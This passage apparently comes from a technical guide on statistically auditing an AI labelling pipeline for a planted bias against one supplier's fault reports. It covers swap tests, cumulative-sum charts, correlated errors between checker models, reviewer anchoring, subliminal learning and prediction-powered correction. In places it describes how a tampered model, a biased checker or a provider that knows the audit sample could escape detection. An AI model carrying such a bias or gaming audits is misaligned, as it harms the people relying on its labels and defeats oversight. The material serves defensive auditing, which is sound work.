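| Overall accuracy, different reports in each run | 4,700 per run |
| Overall accuracy, same reports, 8.7% of labels change by chance | 3,550 |
| Overall accuracy, same reports, no labels change by chance | 515 |
| Share of serious faults missed, A against B, one run | 650 about each supplier |

Kotawala found a smaller benefit from item-by-item comparison on a public leaderboard, where it reduced the required number of items by a median factor of 2.15. The study compared different models, which disagree on many more questions than a model and a slightly altered copy. Even so, 11 of the 40 differences between models were too small for the leaderboard's tests to detect reliably. Kotawala also warns that three of five common sample-size calculations give half the correct number if the user adjusts the result for paired items in the obvious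 way.

Repeating each item and averaging the answers also reduces the noise that comes from the model's own randomness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems and the tester compares only their total scores, the scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces the required difference to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

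The last row of the table needs no earlier run. The normal model catches 90% of serious faults, while the tampered model catches only 80% of A's. The number of serious faults needed for each supplier is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.80)² ≈ 196

Since 30% of reports describe a serious fault, the manufacturer has to label about 650 reports about each supplier. This comparison can find a bias that was present at installation and would therefore also be in the baseline for every later run. But someone has to think to separate the results by supplier, and a gap could also have an innocent cause, such as A's engineers writing less clearly.

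Splitting the results also helps detect other kinds of change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour after harmful training. The overall score didn't change, even though two of the seven had clearly shifted. A later version with 30 questions on each topic, each asked in six ways, could reliably detect changes of about 3 to 11 points in those two. Detecting changes half that size would take four times as many questions.

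### Changing only the name

A swap test replaces one supplier's name with another in real reports, as in the earlier example with 200 serious faults. It needs far fewer reports than a comparison between suppliers because both versions of each report describe the same fault.

With only 60 reports of serious faults at supplier A, the tampered model would miss about 12 of the originals and 6 of the renamed copies. Six labels would therefore change, all from "not serious" to "serious". If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of all six going the same way would be:

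2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03

This is a two-sided sign test. At least six changes, all in the same direction, are needed for a p-value below 0.05, and a sample of 60 serious faults would contain that many only about 56% of the time. With 78 serious faults, the chance rises to 80%. Collecting that many takes about 260 unsorted reports and no human labels.

This calculation assumes that the bias depends only on the name, that the copy contains no other trace of supplier A, and that the model always gives the same text the same label. It also assumes that the reports are independent, so 60 reports about one faulty batch would be much weaker evidence.

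The test can miss a bias tied to content or style, even when no product name is left over. Suppose the tampered model responds to the standard form that A's engineers fill in. The renamed copy has the same layout, so the model underrates both versions and no label changes. Rewriting the report to remove the style would change so much else that a different label would be hard to interpret. Comparing missed faults by supplier would still reveal the bias, because the comparison doesn't depend on what the model is responding to.

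Some biases may appear only when a report has both A's name and the form of A's reports. Removing A's name from A's own reports would reveal such a bias, but adding A's name to B's reports would not. It is therefore safer to start from documents about the supplier under suspicion.

### Separating a name effect from other causes

A name swap also changes the spelling and the tokens the model reads, as *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) points out. A useful control is a name swap that should make no difference. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tested for gender bias in emergency triage, replaced a patient's name with another from the same gender and racial group, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. The manufacturer could swap the names of two suppliers that nobody suspects.

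Researchers who use only one comparison name could mistake an oddity of that name for a difference between groups. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave models the same medical cases under different patient names. One Google model seemed to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men. But on a 10-point scale, the other groups' ratings were 0.13 points higher than those for one white male name, Greg Baker, and only 0.01 points higher than those for the other, Todd Walsh.

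Ordinary models also favour some company names over others. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) inserted the names of 1,200 companies into sentences whose wording already determined the correct label. Across 16 models, Google had the most favourable average score, 0.82 standard deviations above the mean, and Venezuela's state oil company had the least favourable, 0.59 below it. Financial companies did well when models judged product quality but badly when models looked for regulatory violations. Because the direction of the bias can depend on the question, the manufacturer should run the swap test with the pipeline's own prompt.

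Labels can also change when the same document is run again. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a clinical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases. The agent's decisions differed between pairs of identical runs 8.7% of the time. The rate was lowest for sending a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs (17.9%). Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A tester who swapped names and saw 8% of the labels change would therefore learn little without first measuring how many change when the original documents are rerun.

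Counting changes is a poor way to find a bias even after measuring this noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no decision:

expected share of changes = average share on identical reruns + (difference in probability)²

Suppose the tampered model misses serious faults at random, flagging each one with 80% probability under A's name and 90% under B's. Identical reruns would disagree 32% of the time for A and 18% for B, an average of 25%. Swapping the names between runs would raise the average disagreement only to 26%, a difference too small to notice.

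The direction of the changes is much more informative. In this example, 18% of the labels would change to "serious" under B's name and 8% to "not serious". Detecting that imbalance with 80% power takes about 196 serious faults, compared with 78 when the labels never vary by chance. Most real pipelines probably fall between these two cases.

Running each version several times can reduce the noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the disagreement. Extra runs are sometimes more useful than extra documents. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, recommends running 36 sets of matched cases three times instead of 50 sets twice, partly because this measures the noise better.

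### False alarms from repeated tests

If the manufacturer runs twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The true figure may be lower when every run uses the same items and baseline, because the results are then correlated. But an unlucky baseline can affect all the later comparisons. Running the benchmark several times at installation and averaging the results makes an unlucky baseline less likely.

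Testing many subgroups causes the same problem. A manufacturer that tests 20 suppliers every month runs 240 tests a year and should expect about 12 false alarms at the 5% level. Dividing that level by 240 would keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, but the swap test would then need 14 changes in the same direction instead of six, and the comparison between two suppliers would need about 520 serious faults from each instead of 196.

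Young and Matthews faced this problem on a larger scale, making 1,386 comparisons between patients across 24 combinations of models and settings. Of these, 25 gave a p-value below 0.05. Those 25 could have looked alarming if reported alone, but none remained significant after the researchers corrected for the total number of comparisons. Their first set of cases could not have produced a significant result after correction because it contained only six cases. The smallest possible p-value was 2/64, or about 0.03, and correcting for even seven comparisons would raise that to 0.22.

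The same audit found much larger differences between models than between patients. The white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. This variation is another reason to test the exact configuration the pipeline uses.

Instead of setting very strict thresholds, the manufacturer can use new reports to repeat any test that raises an alarm. If both tests use the 5% level, an unchanged model fails both only 0.25% of the time, which gives about a 3% chance of a confirmed false alarm over twelve months. Requiring both tests to fail reduces power, however. Two tests that would each detect the tampering 80% of the time would both detect it only 64% of the time. The manufacturer can recover some of this power by making the second test larger, since that test will seldom be needed.

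### Cumulative-sum charts

Separate monthly tests don't use evidence from earlier months. A model that misses slightly too many faults every month may pass every test, even though the combined results would show a clear pattern. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up these small excesses.

Suppose that each month an expert labels enough new reports to find 20 serious faults at supplier A. The normal model misses two of them on average, and the tampered model misses four. The manufacturer takes the midpoint, three, and updates a score every month:

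new score = old score + faults missed − 3, or zero if the result is negative

The score usually stays near zero with the normal model but tends to rise by about one a month with the tampered model. If the tampered model misses 4, 3, 5, 4 and 4 faults in successive months, the monthly scores are 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5. The score would reach an alarm threshold of 5 in the fifth month, although no single month would look very strange.

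*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the choice of threshold as a trade-off between false alarms and delay. In this example, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about once every 26 years and detects the tampering after about five months on average. The manufacturer could instead raise an alarm whenever the model missed seven or more faults in one month. False alarms would be similarly rare, but detection would take almost a year.

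Because the score can't fall below zero, a long run of good months doesn't delay the response to a later change. However, the chart will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, whereas an e-process limits the chance of ever raising one.

The manufacturer also needs a separate chart for each supplier. With 20 suppliers, a false alarm would occur about every 15 months, and the experts would have to label about 1,300 reports a month. The manufacturer could spread out the work by updating each chart quarterly, but a biased model would then stay in use longer before anyone noticed.

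## Why a second model or reviewer can miss the bias

Organisations often check a model by giving the same documents to a second model or a person and reviewing the cases where the two disagree. This misses any mistake that both make, because they agree on that item and nobody reviews it.

### How often two checkers make the same mistake

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement, the event in which two checkers both accept the same false claim. Its rate among false claims is:

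false agreement = p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the checkers always err on the same claims. The first term is the share of false claims that both would accept by chance, and the second is the additional share due to correlation.

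In the supplier example, the false claim is that a serious fault report isn't serious. Suppose two untampered models each miss 10% of 3,000 serious reports.

| Error correlation | False agreement | Serious reports both models miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | about 98 |
| 1 | 10% | 300 |

Two models can't both miss more reports than the more accurate one misses alone. An untampered checker that misses fewer reports than the tampered model will therefore catch some of the ones the tampered model misses. The tampered model misses 600 of supplier A's 3,000 serious reports. A checker that misses 300 must flag at least 300 of those 600, even if the tampered model also misses every report the checker does. Someone still has to find these among the ordinary disagreements between the models, and a checker with the same planted bias may catch none of them.

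### How similar models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, where most questions have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed on more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

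Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. They had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%.

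These results bear only indirectly on yes-or-no labels. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. How often they are wrong about the same items is therefore what matters. Gorbett and colleagues measured this by having 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether fixed claims were true. Two models both accepted a false claim 30.2% of the time, largely because many of the models said yes too readily. Adjusting for this lowered the rate to 13.3%, with an average error correlation of 0.25.

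A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different developer. The researchers tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

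The benefit was so small partly because correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement, and the rest depended on how often each model was wrong. Under the formula, the same fall in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would lower false agreement from 4.2% to 3.3% for two models with 10% error rates. False agreement for individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An organisation would therefore learn much more by testing a particular pair on its own labelled documents than by checking who made the two models.

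The models in that study answered without reasoning first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives little reason to expect that recent models that do reason share fewer errors. It compares three current language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a model of a different design that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If the errors were independent, the answers would have matched about 50% of the time.

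The shared errors were also mostly in the same direction. On six of seven sets of rating tasks, Jev and all three language models gave lower average scores than the human raters. The raters may have followed conventions missing from the rubric, so the models weren't necessarily too harsh. But if they were, comparing them with one another would not have revealed it.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel of nine was worth:

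effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. About half of the errors on those items were the same mistake, labelling something a contradiction when it wasn't.

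### Finding shared errors through contradictions

Measuring false agreement normally takes human labels, because someone has to know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without labels, that some false agreement exists. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs in which this happens is called the consistency floor, because the false-agreement rate can't be lower.

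Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The consistency floor is 6%, while false agreement is 10%. In the other four pairs, at least one of the models accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Anyone who doesn't know which claim is true can't distinguish this from a correct answer. Collecting more unlabelled answers wouldn't help, because they would look the same if the true and false claims were swapped.

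After the researchers corrected for the tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreement on written answers, depending on the dataset. A manufacturer could apply the idea by asking each model whether a report describes a serious fault and, separately, whether it describes only a minor one. This would catch careless answers, but it's a poor test for a planted bias, because a model that always rates A's serious faults as minor gives consistent answers to both questions.

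### What a second model adds

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written all of them. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

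Some of this gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The mixed pair found only 4.1 percentage points more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another developer, did no better alone than Claude did, so a different model isn't necessarily a useful checker.

The 56.7% is also the highest figure Song got by pairing different runs; the lowest was 44.7%. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

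Even the best mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. If the two reviewers had missed errors independently, they would have missed about 54.

### When the tampering reaches the checker

A pipeline may use the same checkpoint to label reports and to check the labels, with a different prompt for each step. If someone replaces the checkpoint file on the internal server, both steps use the altered version. In the worst case, they give identical labels and miss the same 600 serious reports about supplier A.

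Two models with different names can also share an ancestor. Kim and colleagues found a pair of Llama models that gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong, probably because one was based on the other. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87%, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. The cause could be shared training data or something else, but names are a poor guide to how much two models have in common. If someone plants a bias in a base model, the models built from it may inherit that bias, and later training on clean data may only weaken it, as happened to the biased rater in *BadJudge*.

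A checker can also learn the bias from the model it is supposed to check. Organisations often save money by training a small model on a large model's labels, which engineers call distillation. If the large model underrates A's faults, the small one will learn to do the same. Removing every report about A from the training data may not prevent this.

A second model or reviewer can miss the bias because of an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats. They collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of random numbers, and train a "student" model on them. When they then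 ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on the training method and the prompt. In one Qwen model, training through an adapter raised the share of answers mentioning wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training. Without that introduction, the share was 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

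*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did get a preference to transfer with full training, in a much smaller model. It also tested whether the teacher and student have to start from the same model. For each kind of pairing, it counted how often the student had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every comparison student that had learned from an unbiased model.

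| Teacher and student | Runs with a clear transfer | Typical increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 points |
| Same design, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models was possible but usually slight. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer through lists of numbers between an OLMo and a Qwen model. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites evidence that preferences can pass between different models when the training requests cover a wide range of subjects, which is closer to how organisations train small models. Tang and colleagues also found more consistent transfer when the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of its finished text.

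These experiments all concern simple preferences, mostly for animals, so they don't show whether a small bias in severity ratings would spread the same way. A checker is most worrying if it started from the same base model as the main model and was then trained on the main model's outputs. For a checker with a different base model, ordinary training on biased labels is probably a much greater danger than subliminal learning.

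### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

A human reviewer doesn't share the model's weights but may still repeat its mistakes if they see its answer before deciding. Psychologists call this pull towards the first answer "anchoring".

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. In the main test, five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers kept any theme that at least three of them chose. When people couldn't see GPT-4's suggested themes, their labels included 40% of them. When they could, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. People who saw the suggestions felt more confident about the task but didn't finish faster.

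Seeing GPT-4's suggestions also changed the findings. The theme of people basing vaccine decisions on data appeared in 4 excerpts when annotators worked alone and in 19 when they saw the suggestions. Scoring GPT-4 against the assisted labels also made it seem much more accurate, raising its average score from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. An organisation that builds its benchmark by having staff correct the model's labels could easily make a biased model look good.

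Choosing themes is partly a matter of opinion, and some suggestions may have pointed out themes people had overlooked. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with definite answers in *Bias in the Loop*. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

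Nobody in the experiment worked without suggestions, so the 31% may partly reflect how hard the rules were. People with favourable views of AI missed more errors than sceptics. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions in a row, though one might expect that to make people more careful.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,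 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Suppose the manufacturer's staff read all 20,000 fault reports with the tampered model's labels on the screen and correct 31% of the missed serious faults. The model missed 600 for supplier A and 300 for supplier B, so 414 and 207 remain. The false gap between the suppliers shrinks from 3 percentage points to about 2.1, which is still statistically significant, and managers now believe people have checked the result. If the staff read only the reports the model flagged, they won't see any of the missed faults. Reviewers should therefore see a sample drawn from all the reports and record their own answers before they see the model's.

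### Counting disagreements by direction and supplier

An untampered second model can still expose the bias if the analyst looks at the pattern of disagreements, not just their number. Suppose this checker has the normal model's sensitivity (90%) and specificity (95%), and its errors are independent of the main model's. The table shows the expected disagreements on 10,000 reports about supplier A. The last two rows cover cases where the checker itself is biased.

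| Main model | Checker | Only main model flags | Only checker flags | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 600 | 600 | 12.1% |
| Tampered | Normal | 570 | 870 | 14.5% |
| Tampered | Same bias | 810 | 810 | 16.3% |
| Normal | Flags too many of A's reports | 590 | 890 | 14.8% |

With a normal checker, the tampering raises total disagreement only from about 12% to 14.5%. Two honest models could easily differ by that much, so the total would worry few people. The direction is much more revealing. Two models with the same error rates should each flag about as many reports that the other doesn't, but here the split is 870 to 570:

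z = (870 − 570) / √(870 + 570) ≈ 7.9

Chance would almost never produce such an imbalance. The manufacturer could detect it without human labels, and would need about 1,250 reports on supplier A to have an 80% chance of doing so. To detect the tampering by comparing the total disagreement rates for A and B, it would need about 3,100 reports on each supplier.

The imbalance of 300 is the difference between the number of A's reports that the checker flags (3,050) and the number that the tampered model flags (2,750). Correlation between the models' errors doesn't change this difference, but it makes the other disagreements rarer. The expected split is about 700 to 400 with a correlation of 0.25, and 300 to 0 with a verified clean copy of the same model and no randomness. An untampered checker whose errors are similar to the main model's therefore makes this test more sensitive, although it catches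 fewer individual mistakes.

Separating the counts by supplier is just as important, because a checker that is generally stricter than the main model will flag more reports about every supplier, which isn't evidence of tampering. In the example, the split for supplier B is about 600 to 600, so the imbalance is specific to A. Combining the two suppliers would give a split of about 1,475 to 1,175 and hide the fact that the difference came entirely from A's reports.

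The third row of the table shows the main weakness. If both models have the same bias, they disagree more often than two normal models would, but equally in both directions. An even split in their disagreements is therefore reassuring only if the manufacturer has good reason to think the tampering couldn't have affected the checker.

The counts also can't show which model is at fault. In the last row, the main model is normal and the checker wrongly flags an extra 300 of A's reports. The split is 890 to 590, almost the same as when the main model is tampered with. Two untampered models may also differ on A's reports because A's engineers write in an unusual style. A third model could break the tie, but its vote would be weak evidence if it shared an ancestor or a blind spot with one of the other two.

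The manufacturer can usually tell which model is wrong by having an expert read some of the reports that only the checker flagged, without seeing either model's label. About 62% of those reports will describe serious faults if the main model is missing A's faults, but only about 30% will if the checker is exaggerating them. In a random sample of 50, that is roughly 31 serious reports versus 15.

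## Correcting results with a random sample of human labels

An expert who reads a few dozen disputed reports can tell the manufacturer which model is wrong. If experts instead label a random sample of all the reports, the manufacturer can correct the totals without knowing what caused the model's errors, because the sample shows how far the model's labels are from the experts' on average.

### Prediction-powered inference

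Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method, building on older techniques from survey research. For a rate, the estimate is:

corrected rate = average model output over all items + average of (human label − model output) over the labelled sample

A serious report counts as 1 and any other report as 0, so in the second average each serious fault the model missed adds 1, each false alarm subtracts 1, and each correct label adds nothing.

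Suppose experts label 1,000 random reports about each supplier. For supplier A, they should find about 60 serious faults that the tampered model missed and 35 false alarms, which gives a correction of (60 − 35) / 1,000, or +2.5 percentage points. For supplier B, they should find about 30 missed faults and 35 false alarms, a correction of −0.5 points. The table shows the expected results.

| | A | B | B minus A, with 95% interval |
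|---|---|---|---|
| Model's rate, all reports | 27.5% | 30.5% | 3.0 ± 1.3 points |
| Correction from the sample | +2.5 | −0.5 | |
| Corrected rate | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 ± 2.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 ± 4.0 points |

The bias cancels because the model's output appears in both parts of the formula with opposite signs. If tampering lowers the model's average by 3 points, it raises the expected correction by 3 points. The method therefore needs no assumption about how accurate the model is or what kind of mistakes it makes.

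The model's accuracy affects only the width of the interval:

corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (human label − model output) / n + variance of model output / N)

Here n is the number of labelled items and N is the number the model processed. To get the interval for the difference between two suppliers, the analyst adds their variances before taking the square root. With the untampered model, the interval would be ±2.6 points instead of ±2.8, so the tampering makes the manufacturer's estimate slightly less precise. Using human labels alone, the manufacturer would need about 2,100 labels per supplier to match ±2.8.

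The correction applies to totals and doesn't show which unlabelled reports the model got wrong. If the manufacturer has to repair every serious fault, it still has to find the ones the model missed.

### Testing for differential error

The gap between the two corrections is a test for differential error. If the model's errors affected both suppliers' rates equally, the corrections would differ only by chance. In the example, the gap is 3.0 points with a 95% interval of ±2.5, so it is statistically significant.

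Because results vary from sample to sample, the test would detect this tampering about two-thirds of the time with 1,000 labels per supplier. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,400 labels per supplier, more than twice as many as a comparison of missed faults alone would need. But the test covers both missed faults and false alarms, and it measures exactly the error that distorts the comparison between suppliers. A gap near zero with a wide interval is weak evidence that the model treats the suppliers alike, so the manufacturer should use the corrected rates whatever the test finds.

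### Design-based supervised learning

Analysts who use regression need an outcome for every document, not just a corrected total. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, provide one with a method called design-based supervised learning. It gives each labelled document an adjusted outcome:

adjusted outcome = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of being labelled

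Documents without a human label keep their prediction. This can be the language model's own label, but Egami and colleagues train a second, simpler model to predict the human label from the language model's output and other facts about the document. They never predict a document's label with a model trained on that same label, because this would make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

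Suppose the tampered model labels a serious report "not serious", and the report has a 10% chance of going to an expert. If an expert labels it, its adjusted outcome is 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.1 = 10. Otherwise it stays at 0. Both values are wrong for a single report, but the average over many such reports is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, the correct value. A regression on the adjusted outcomes would therefore give an expected coefficient of zero for supplier A, instead of the false −3 points.

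The central condition is that the analyst knows each document's chance of being labelled and that this chance is never zero. The chance can vary between documents. For example, the manufacturer could label 20% of the reports the model flagged and 5% of the rest, as long as it recorded those rates and used them in the formula.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets, using 100 human labels for each. In one, a language model identified misinformation with 77.6% accuracy, but its estimate of the misinformation rate was biased by 9 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 0.6% of the time. The correction removed the bias, and the intervals then contained the true rate 96.2% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a set of toxic comments, where the model was only 56.6% accurate, the correction removed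 a bias of almost 35 points, but the typical error was 4.9 points, barely below the 5.0 for the human labels alone.

### Choosing what to label

Having experts label only the reports the model is unsure about can leave the bias from tampering in place. Suppose the tampered model is unsure about all its ordinary mistakes but confident about the 300 serious reports on supplier A that the tampering made it miss. Experts label every uncertain report and correct the mistakes. For A, they add 300 other serious reports that the model missed and remove 350 false alarms, so the count goes from 2,750 to 2,700. For B, the count goes from 3,050 to 3,000. The rates are now 27% and 30%, so the false gap is still 3 points.

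The 300 planted errors had no chance of being labelled, so no formula can recover them. If every confident answer had been given a 5% chance of being labelled, experts would have seen about 15 of the 300. The formula would have counted each of these 20 times, so on average its estimate would have included all 300.

In *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), Zrnic and Candès show how to concentrate labelling on uncertain items without breaking the condition, by giving those items a higher chance of being labelled and weighting each label by the inverse of its chance. This gives narrower intervals when the model's uncertainty reflects its real errors. When it doesn't, extreme sampling chances can make the estimate very noisy, according to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025). For example, a surprising label on an item with a 0.1% chance of being labelled would count 1,000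 times.

Giving every report from the same supplier an equal chance of being selected for human labelling is a safer default for an organisation worried about tampering. The model's confidence comes from the same weights that an attacker may have changed, so it is a poor guide to where the planted errors are.

The way staff draw and use the sample matters too:

- They should draw it after the model has labelled everything. A provider that knew in advance which reports experts would check could answer those correctly, and the correction would be too small.
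- They should subtract the labels that the pipeline actually produced. If they reran A's sampled reports on a clean copy, they would get a correction of −0.5 points and lower A's rate from 27.5% to 27.0%.
- They should label every report they draw. If experts skip the confusing ones, those reports effectively have no chance of being labelled.
- They should draw a new sample for each new body of documents, since both the documents and the model may have changed.

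In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an item's chance of being labeled depends on its unknown answer. Every method they tried was biased, including using human labels alone. They also warn against using the same labels to train the model and to correct its results, because the model will make unusually few mistakes on those items.

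### Cost

If an expert takes three minutes per report, 2,000 labels take 100 hours. That is a lot for a routine summary but probably not for a decision about a large contract. As a rule of thumb, a model that explains half the variation in the outcome halves the number of labels needed (*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026).

Using the model's probability for each category, instead of a single label, can improve the results further. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked three models for these probabilities on three sets of texts, then corrected the results with human labels. With the simple correction, using probabilities reduced the error in regression coefficients by 3% to 21% for the same number of human labels. The reduction was only 0.6% to 4% when they trained a second model to make the predictions, as Egami and colleagues do. But the method with a second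 model did better than human labels alone in every comparison, while the simple correction sometimes did worse.

Results corrected with a small sample may be inconclusive. *Large Language Model Hacking* found that such corrections reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Much of this increase occurs because the corrected interval is wider to account for labeling errors. With an interval of ±2.8 points, the manufacturer will usually fail to detect a real difference of 2 points between suppliers. It can label more reports or accept that it doesn't know. The uncorrected labels give a narrower interval, but it doesn't answer the question either because it ignores labeling errors.

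### Rare outcomes

The correction is least helpful for rare outcomes. Suppose only 2% of supplier A's reports describe serious faults. A sample of 1,000 reports would contain about 20 that do, and the tampered model would wrongly flag about 49 others. Those errors make the correction so noisy that the interval for A's rate is ±1.5 points, compared with ±0.9 from the human labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying the model's output by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 gives the average of the human labels. The method uses the weight that should give the narrowest interval, which here would be about 0.2. The interval would shrink to ±0.8 points, which is still wide for a rate of 2%. With large samples, an attacker who made the model's output useless could therefore do little more harm than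 forcing the manufacturer to rely on its human labels.

Even random sampling can fail when the outcome is extremely rare. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested several sampling methods on 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. When they labelled 2.5% of the payments, a random sample contained between five and six frauds on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate 92% of the time. The intervals from three methods that favoured uncertain payments contained the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time.

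Every payment had some chance of being labelled, so these methods are valid with enough labels, but 2.5% was too few. The researchers suspect that their initial model's confident mistakes made the problem worse. It gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the methods rarely chose them for labelling. A sample without them gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. A planted bias could produce the same kind of confident mistakes.

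### Noisy or influenced labels

The correction makes the result agree with the human labels, so it also reproduces their mistakes. If the experts are more lenient towards one supplier, their labels can create a false difference between suppliers, just as a biased model can. Hiding the supplier's name would help where the experts can judge severity without it.

Taking the majority answer from several people doesn't remove mistakes they share. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated 50,000 items and had two error-prone coders label 10% of them. Some items were hard for both coders, so their errors were correlated. Correcting the automated labels with the coders' majority label left a large bias, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true regression coefficient.

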